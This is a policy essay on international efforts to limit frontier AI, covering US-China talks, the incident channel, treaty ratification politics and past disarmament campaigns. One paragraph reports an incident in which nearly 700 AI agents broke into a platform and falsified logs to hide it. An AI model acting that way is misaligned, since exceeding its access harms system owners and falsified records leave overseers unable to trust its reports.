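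Baker's advice to start with a weak system and strengthen it is reasonable if the danger grows slowly. The ozone layer thinned over decades, and a few more years of CFCs made the damage worse without making it permanent. But if an AI agreement began with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, countries might never get the chance to lower it if someone lost control of a model trained below that level.

The biggest obstacle is that nobody has a good replacement for frontier AI. Existing models and specialized systems, such as those for drug discovery, could meet many of the same needs and still make money. But OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up their main business and the enormous profits their investors expect, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and it had a substitute that did the same job. Governments that see superintelligence as the key to military power would be even less satisfied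 with a substitute, because they want to be ahead of their rivals.

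## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have signed declarations on AI, opened talks about it and written one binding treaty, but none of these limits how quickly anyone may develop AI.

| Step | Who joined | Kind of commitment | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Declaration | Nothing enforceable |
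| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | States that ratify it | Binding treaty | Make their use of AI respect human rights |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Declaration | Nothing enforceable |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | Dialogue | Meet and exchange views |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Practical arrangement | Alert each other, in cases not yet defined |
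| Military AI understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Spoken understanding | Nothing in writing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Declaration | Nothing enforceable |
| Manchester Compact, planned for November 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Probably a declaration | Not yet negotiated |

### Bletchley and the treaty

In November 2023 Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signers promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, but the declaration did not require them to restrict AI companies. The summit also led to the expert review now known as the International AI Safety Report.

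The closest thing to a limit was a voluntary promise by 16 companies at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set its own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments had largely moved on to other subjects. JD Vance, the American vice president, said there that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

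The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and leaves out most research and development. Training a frontier model is mostly research and development, so a country could ratify the treaty and still let its companies race.

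The convention takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after opening for signature, it still lacked those five ratifications. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, but China took no part in the negotiations.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Under Biden, American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, China confirmed plans for a new formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

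On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks. That made agreement easier but removed the main thing Washington could offer Beijing in exchange for limits on AI.

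Five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

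Experts interviewed by VOA differ on which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would probably cover the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which nearly 700 agents broke into an AI platform and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Chan's might not, because the damage was minor. Neither would clearly cover a breach that Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent, since it affected a third country.

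Triolo also points out that a government can report only what it knows, so each government would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents.

Even with a well-designed channel, the two governments would tell each other only about things that had already gone wrong. Neither would have to warn the other before its companies trained a far more capable model. The second stage of MIRI's six-stage plan includes such warnings, so the channel as announced covers only part of that stage.

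### Whether the dialogue has met

China and the United States have talked about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges during the trade consultations before the September summit. But it is doubtful whether the formal dialogue met by its November deadline.

On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China were still setting up the incident channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials were due to settle the details of the channel on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.

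The official Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working channel. It reports that Xi urged both countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI risks. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the White House had published no account by the next day. So the deadline seems to have passed without a separate session, unless the presidents' hour-long conversation counts as one.

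### The unwritten promise on military AI

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding in Shenzhen about AI in war. He gave three versions of it: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

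A rule about any military decision would reach into daily operations, because armies use AI to analyse drone footage and rank possible threats. A rule about launching major operations would apply only occasionally, and might be satisfied if a general approved an attack and machines then chose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the same question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole.

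According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese account says that AI must remain under human control but doesn't mention the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is therefore weaker than a declaration, which at least provides a text to cite when a government breaks it.

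The understanding may still do some good if it makes commanders more careful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. But the American armed forces are moving quickly towards autonomy. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before Bessent's interview.

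Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this one in writing, but it created no legal duty and no means of checking compliance. Both governments probably gave up little by making it, because neither had shown any wish to let a computer make that decision. Still, the promise had a clear subject, which makes it a better starting point for a treaty than the Shenzhen understanding.

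### Wider plans

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

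Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't impose one. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

Britain wants a declaration from the countries that matter most. It will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes its leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

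1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All four concern how companies develop and use AI, but none addresses how fast they develop it. Burnham's advisers at the AI Security Institute worry about that speed. In a letter he had them publish, they wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They found no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

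The first guardrail, taken literally, would forbid building a very capable system if nobody can yet show that people could step in when it goes wrong. Britain has not said so publicly. Whether the compact slows AI development may depend on whether the guardrail becomes a condition for going ahead or only an aim.

Burnham admits that the world can't wait until November 2027. Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can complete alone was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in the year before the summit. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December, so some of the work could start earlier. But the G20 decides by consensus, and the United States has already asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

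### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Trump has repeatedly rejected international limits on AI. In Shenzhen, a few hours before he met Xi, he told leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

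The day after his speech in Shenzhen, however, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump may accept rules that two leaders settle between themselves but not rules that an international body imposes. If so, a narrow deal with China remains possible. But a limit strict enough to slow AI would almost certainly cost more than he says he would accept.

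Bessent, who runs the talks with China, said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead", but insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In September he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

Xi is much friendlier to international rules. In a speech in July he said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But he wants AI to spread faster, especially in poorer countries, and describes unequal access as the danger. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month.

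Chinese state media reject proposals for a slowdown more directly. The Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back, and Sacks says Beijing has turned the idea down. Asia Times (2026) describes a common view among Chinese commentators that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. A government that believed this would treat an American offer to slow down as a sign that it was winning the race.

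Both countries are also making agreements that help them compete. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The next day the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries.

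### Do small steps lead to limits?

Supporters of small steps can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk war, and to give advance notice of some missile tests. SALT I followed in 1972.

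The hotline was probably less important than the order of events makes it look. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to both the hotline and the test ban, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for years afterwards. Their 1971 agreement to report nuclear accidents came out of the SALT negotiations, in which they were already bargaining over arms limits. The United States and China have no such negotiations on AI.

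A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

The more practical argument for these steps is that they would make governments build things a later treaty would need. Each government would have to find out what its own companies' systems were doing in order to report incidents, and would need officials who could run safety tests in order to compare results. The United States has a lot to build, since its body responsible for such tests gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel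 that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reported. But he also thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Small steps could also take the place of limits. A leader under pressure to act on AI can point to a summit, a hotline and a promise about human control without asking any company to slow down. American officials make this more likely by presenting the talks as separate from the race and ruling out letting them grow into international governance. Even if the talks never lead to a treaty, they could still prevent a war if a hotline call stops one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack.

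The talks have so far produced little that a treaty could build on. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. A written definition of an AI incident and a legal requirement that companies in both countries report incidents would show that the two governments were building something they could later use to check compliance with limits, whereas another unwritten promise to keep humans in control would not.

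## How a government comes to sign and ratify

If Trump and Xi agreed on a limit for AI, each would still have to get it accepted at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, officials, companies and voters at another, and a sensible move at one table can hurt the leader at the other.

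A government's win-set is the set of international deals it could get accepted at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. Acceptance means more than a formal vote. Putnam gives the example of labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated abroad. Similarly, if inspectors depended on AI companies' help, the companies could wreck a treaty the Senate had approved by refusing to cooperate.

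### When win-sets overlap

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a deal's strictness is rated from 0 (no limits on AI) to 10 (a complete halt). The American government could get any deal from 1 to 5 accepted at home. China's leaders would accept 4 to 8, because they think a weaker deal would leave the American lead untouched. The two could then agree on anything from 4 to 5. The table shows what different kinds of domestic pressure in the United States might do.

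| Pressure in the United States | American win-set | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–5 | 4–5 |
| Voters persuade legislators that the race is dangerous | 1–7 | 4–7 |
| They also persuade them to reject weak deals | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Companies persuade legislators that limits would ruin the economy | 1–3 | None |
| Some legislators insist on at least 6, and the rest still refuse more than 5 | None | None |

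Legislators compare a deal with having no deal, so they will accept a wider range of deals when they think having none would be harmful. A campaign that convinces them the race is dangerous can therefore make ratification more likely, even if it never mentions a particular treaty.

The third row shows why negotiators sometimes like having difficult voters. If Beijing believes that Congress will reject anything below 5, it has a reason to offer 5. Jimmy Carter's negotiators used this tactic when they warned Panama that a canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But in the last row, the deal fails because people who want a stricter one join people who want none. Something similar happened to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, which some Americans opposed as too harsh on Germany and others as too lenient.

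Publicity is risky. Putnam thinks that it often draws in people who don't mind if the talks fail, and that it reduced both sides' room to negotiate over the Panama Canal. Woodrow Wilson toured the United States to win support for the Versailles treaty, and the Senate rejected it anyway.

Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to let domestic oil prices rise. Each promise already had influential supporters at home who had been losing the argument. American officials invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil. An American official who wanted limits on AI could use a British or Chinese demand in the same way. A British demand would probably help more, since Putnam expects foreign arguments to persuade more often when the countries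 have close relations.

### The legal routes

| Route | Who must approve | Who can block it | A voter's main hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| American treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | 34 senators if all 100 attend, or leaders who never schedule a vote | Two senators |
| Agreement passed by Congress | Both houses | Either house, and usually 41 senators | Two senators and a representative |
| American executive agreement | The president | Congress or the courts, afterwards | The presidential election |
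| British treaty | The government, after 21 sitting days in Parliament | The House of Commons | Their member of Parliament |
| European Union treaty | The Council and usually the European Parliament | Either of them | Their national government and members of the European Parliament |
| Chinese treaty | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | In practice, the Communist Party's leaders | Almost none |

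**The United States.** The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties shrinks the American win-set. Suppose the strictest deals that senators would accept are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 10. A deal as strict as 4.9 could then get 51 votes, but one that needed 67 could be no stricter than 3.3. In the example, China would accept nothing below 4, so the two-thirds rule alone would rule out any deal. The Senate also gives voters in small states much more weight. The 17 least populous states have about 7% of the population but 34 senators, enough to block any treaty.

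A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to pass an agreement as they would a law. Richard Nixon did this with the SALT I limits on missile launchers, which passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, *The Ratification Premium*, 2018). Opponents in the Senate can usually demand 60 votes to end debate on such a measure. On the invented scale, 60 votes would allow a strictness of exactly 4, which is just enough for China.

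An executive agreement is faster because the president makes it alone. The emergency deal that Jeremie Harris expects after an AI disaster would probably take this form. But to make AI companies comply, the president would need existing legal powers or a new law from Congress. A 1961 statute also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the president commits the country to significant limits on its armaments, and it is unclear whether that covers commercial AI. The next president can also withdraw from an executive agreement. Barack Obama made a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 without the Senate's consent, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. A treaty offers limited extra protection, since presidents left both the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote.

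**Britain.** The British government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister publishes the treaty and puts it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, typically five weeks or more. If neither house votes against it in that time, the government may ratify. If only the House of Lords votes against it, ministers can still ratify by explaining why they think they should. If the House of Commons votes against it, ministers must give the same explanation and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can vote against it again, in theory indefinitely.

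In practice, the government controls most of the Commons' timetable and needn't allow a debate. ConservativeHome's *Parliament should play a more active role* (2024) reports that ministers were criticised for giving the Commons no time to debate a treaty with Rwanda, even though the Lords had advised delay. A government can also avoid the procedure by choosing an agreement that isn't legally binding, as a speaker complained in a Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*. The procedure wouldn't apply to the Manchester Compact if the Compact turns out to be a declaration. Members of Parliament would have more power over a treaty that required new British law, because they would have to pass that law.

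**The European Union.** The European Commission negotiates on instructions from the Council, where national ministers sit. The Council needs the European Parliament's consent for most major agreements, but not for those that concern only foreign and security policy. The Parliament can reject a text but can't amend it. In 2012 it rejected a trade agreement on counterfeiting after large protests. If an agreement covers powers that the member states have kept, each of them may have to ratify it too. This gives voters a second chance to influence it but can delay ratification by years. The EU can apply some agreements before the Parliament consents. It planned to do so with its trade deal with Britain, according to *Parliament’s role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement*.

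In **China**, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. Party leaders settle major questions before the committee considers them, so the real bargaining takes place earlier, among the leaders, ministries, armed forces and large companies, and citizens can't vote any of these people out.

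China's leaders still need the support of powerful groups. Unelected groups can have a special role in ratification, as Japan's military did with the London Naval Treaty of 1930. But Putnam points out that diplomats from a dictatorship have trouble claiming that pressure at home prevents them from making a concession. American negotiators can make that claim more easily, though China also has more reason to doubt that they can deliver what they promise.

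Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government cannot deliver on an agreement it made. For example, a president may sign a treaty in good faith and then fail to get it through the Senate. This may look much like cheating to another government that has already started to hold back its own AI companies.

### Three treaties in the Senate

The Senate never voted on **SALT II**. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, when many senators thought Carter had neglected defence. Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military questions, offered to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending by 4–5% a year above inflation instead of the planned 3%. Carter resisted for months and then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification.

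Kreps and colleagues quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid-to-late August. If he is right, a delay of about four months prevented Carter from getting the treaty ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union still largely kept to its limits until 1986, so an unratified treaty isn't always worthless.

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The vote was 48 to 51, which was 19 votes short of the two thirds needed. No Democrat voted against the treaty, but only 7% of Republicans voted for it. It would have failed even under a simple majority rule. Bower (2008) writes that people saw the vote as the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency.

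New START passed the Senate by 71 to 26 in December 2010. Obama's party had 57 seats, so he needed at least nine Republicans. Administration officials spoke or wrote to Jon Kyl, the Republican whom colleagues trusted most on the subject, at least thirty times. Obama also promised $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons, which he acknowledged was more than he would have preferred. Kyl still refused to support the treaty, but another conservative Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, endorsed it.

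Voters had little to do with this result. In a Pew survey that month, most Americans supported New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Public support allowed senators to vote yes but put little pressure on them to do so. A Tennessee voter who wrote to Corker probably had more influence than a Californian whose senators already supported the treaty.

### Why hawks find it easier

Kreps and colleagues offer an explanation for why Carter and Obama had to pay so much. A president knows more than most senators about whether a rival will keep its promises. A hawk, who generally prefers military strength to compromise, will sign only if the deal looks safe. A dove might want to cut weapons enough to sign a deal that looks unsafe. Suppose senators think there is a 60% chance that a deal is safe. A hawk's signature removes their doubt, but the signature of a dove who would sign either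 way leaves them at 60%.

A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject and has seen the same intelligence. That senator can ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The endorsement can still reassure other senators who know about the concession, because a hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe deal.

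The evidence comes from two pairs of treaties, each with one treaty from a Republican president and one from a Democrat. George W. Bush's SORT passed the Senate unanimously in 2003 despite having no inspections of its own. New START set similar limits and had much better checks, yet Obama had to commit $85 billion to get it ratified. Nixon also promised new submarines and bombers to get SALT I through, but he had wanted them anyway.

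Four cases are too few to prove the theory, and they differed in more than the president's party. Russia had invaded Georgia between SORT and New START, and Republicans had a political motive to deny Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues say that such partisanship is effectively impossible to distinguish from honest doubts about a treaty. They also find no significant difference between the parties in how often presidents get their treaties ratified. This fits their claim that doves have to give more in return for ratification but don't necessarily fail.

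To get an AI treaty ratified, a president might have to offer senators concessions such as more money for military AI or tighter controls on chips. The military money could undo part of the slowdown, and the chip controls could make China less willing to take part. The concessions could also be larger than for a nuclear treaty. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, whereas AI companies and their investors would have reasons to bargain over a limit on training compute. Senators would also hear from the companies' experts, so they would depend less on what the president told them.

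A hawkish president's advantage matters only if he wants a deal. In the model, the most hawkish presidents sign nothing, because the least their rival would accept is more than they would give. Trump may be in that position on AI, since he rejects anything that would "stifle" it. If he changed his mind, he could probably win over Republican senators who would reject the same text from a Democrat.

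In autocracies, doves may be the better peacemakers. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a dove who doesn't have to convince voters is free to pursue cooperation. His two cases are the Soviet dove Gorbachev, who made peace with the American hawk Reagan, and Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who made peace with the Israeli hawk Menachem Begin. For AI, this suggests that the best pairing would be an American hawk and a Chinese leader who really wants limits. Xi's calls for international rules sound dovish, but he hasn't offered to slow Chinese developers.

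### Treaty speed and AI speed

The model evaluator METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months Anthropic gave in June. The table applies that rate to the time between when a treaty is signed and when it takes effect.

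| Treaty | From signature to force | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | About 2 months | 1.5-fold |
| SALT I launcher limits, 1972 | About 4 months | 2-fold |
| New START, 2010 | About 10 months | 7-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 20 months | 47-fold |

AI may be improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like these to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate progress on messy, real tasks. But even if the true doubling time were seven months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about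 sevenfold in 20 months.

Negotiations take time too. The formal SALT I talks lasted about two and a half years, long enough for a more than 300-fold increase at METR's rate. SORT took only five months to negotiate, but it required little of either side.

A treaty's terms affect how quickly it can take effect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification by only three governments, all of which wanted it, and it took effect about two months after signing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications and took about twenty months. An AI treaty could take effect as soon as the United States and China had ratified it, with other countries joining later. If the Senate were willing, that might also take about two months.

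The Senate might also object to the quick updates that an AI treaty would need. Under the MIRI draft, senators could approve a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and find two years later that Washington and Beijing had lowered it to 10²² without another vote. Some senators would probably reject the treaty for that reason.

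## What past citizen campaigns for treaties achieved

Voters seldom decide whether a legislature approves a finished treaty, but they can press for one before governments have agreed to negotiate. Four large campaigns did this, three of them against nuclear weapons.

| Campaign | Demand | Size | Main allies in government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against nuclear tests, 1954–63 | An end to testing | 32 million signatures in Japan alone | Some of President Kennedy's advisers | Tests moved underground |
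| Nuclear Freeze, 1980–84 | A mutual American and Soviet halt to new nuclear weapons | About 1 million people at one rally | Democrats in the House | No freeze, but earlier arms talks |
| Against landmines, 1992–97 | A ban on antipersonnel mines | More than 1,000 organizations | Canada, Norway, Austria | A treaty with 162 members today |
| For a nuclear weapons ban, 2007–17 | A ban on nuclear weapons | More than 400 organizations | Austria, Mexico, South Africa | A treaty with 75 members, none of them nuclear-armed |

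### Fallout and baby teeth

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, in radioactive fallout. Women in Japan started a petition against the bomb, and 32 million people eventually signed it, according to *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004). In the United States the main groups were the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace.

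Campaigners against nuclear tests could point to evidence in people's own homes. The tests released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves chemically like calcium. It fell on pastures, passed into cows' milk and ended up in children's bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and they collected about 300,000 over the next twelve years. The first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 levels rising in children born in the early 1950s. The survey made parents worry about fallout, though it couldn't show how many children would fall ill. When President John F. Kennedy defended the test ban on television in July 1963, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones.

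The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved nuclear tests underground, but it also weakened the disarmament movement. Many activists thought the treaty had ended the nuclear crisis, while others were exhausted or turned to the Vietnam War, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. A modest AI treaty could similarly weaken the campaign for a stricter one.

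### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put on a ballot, and it spread quickly after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and his officials talked about fighting a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 about 1 million people gathered in New York's Central Park, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). That November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum. Polls during the decade found 70 to 80 percent support.

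In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution wasn't binding, so members could vote for a popular idea without giving up any weapons. Later that month the House voted for money to develop the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze, and it never became American policy.

### The landmine treaty and the countries leaving it

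Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They worked with mine survivors, doctors and aid workers, and argued that a weapon that keeps killing farmers and children long after a war is unacceptable whatever its military use. They also had the support of governments willing to act without the great powers. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other countries to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

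The landmine ban treaty took fourteen months, which is very fast for a treaty, and leaving out reluctant countries made that speed possible. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. The treaty still had some influence on countries outside it. Several American presidents restricted the use of mines, although the Trump administration reversed earlier limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

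No country left the landmine treaty until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made Russia's neighbours reconsider. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The speaker of Lithuania's parliament explained that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions", according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*.

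Members can't complete a withdrawal while at war, so Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine has since made and used mines.

Campaigners tried to stop the withdrawals. At least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five countries left anyway. Moral pressure stopped being enough once these governments feared an invasion by a country outside the treaty and thought they might need mines.

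The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. But Myanmar and Syria, which had the most casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, have never joined.

### The nuclear weapons ban

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, copied much of this approach. Campaigners and friendly governments held conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people, then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

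All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. In WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the campaign's president, Melissa Parke, said the conference had still influenced them. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded compensation for test victims. The timing is consistent with her claim, but neither step reduces the number of nuclear weapons.

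Allies that rely on American nuclear weapons stay away too. Japan and the NATO members didn't even send observers to the review conference, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. The Arms Control Association reported that Japan had also missed the previous meeting, in 2025, despite strong pressure at home after a group of Japanese atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Like the nuclear ban, a ban on superintelligence could attract a hundred countries without binding anyone able to build it. The middle-power plan described earlier is meant to avoid this by adding trade penalties, which the nuclear ban doesn't have.

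### What moved the governments

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote *Confronting the Bomb*, gives protest most of the credit for nuclear restraint. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest made American presidents more willing to start arms talks. Christopher Ford, who was the American assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation from 2018 to 2021, rejects both accounts in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). He credits military strength and changes in relations between the superpowers.

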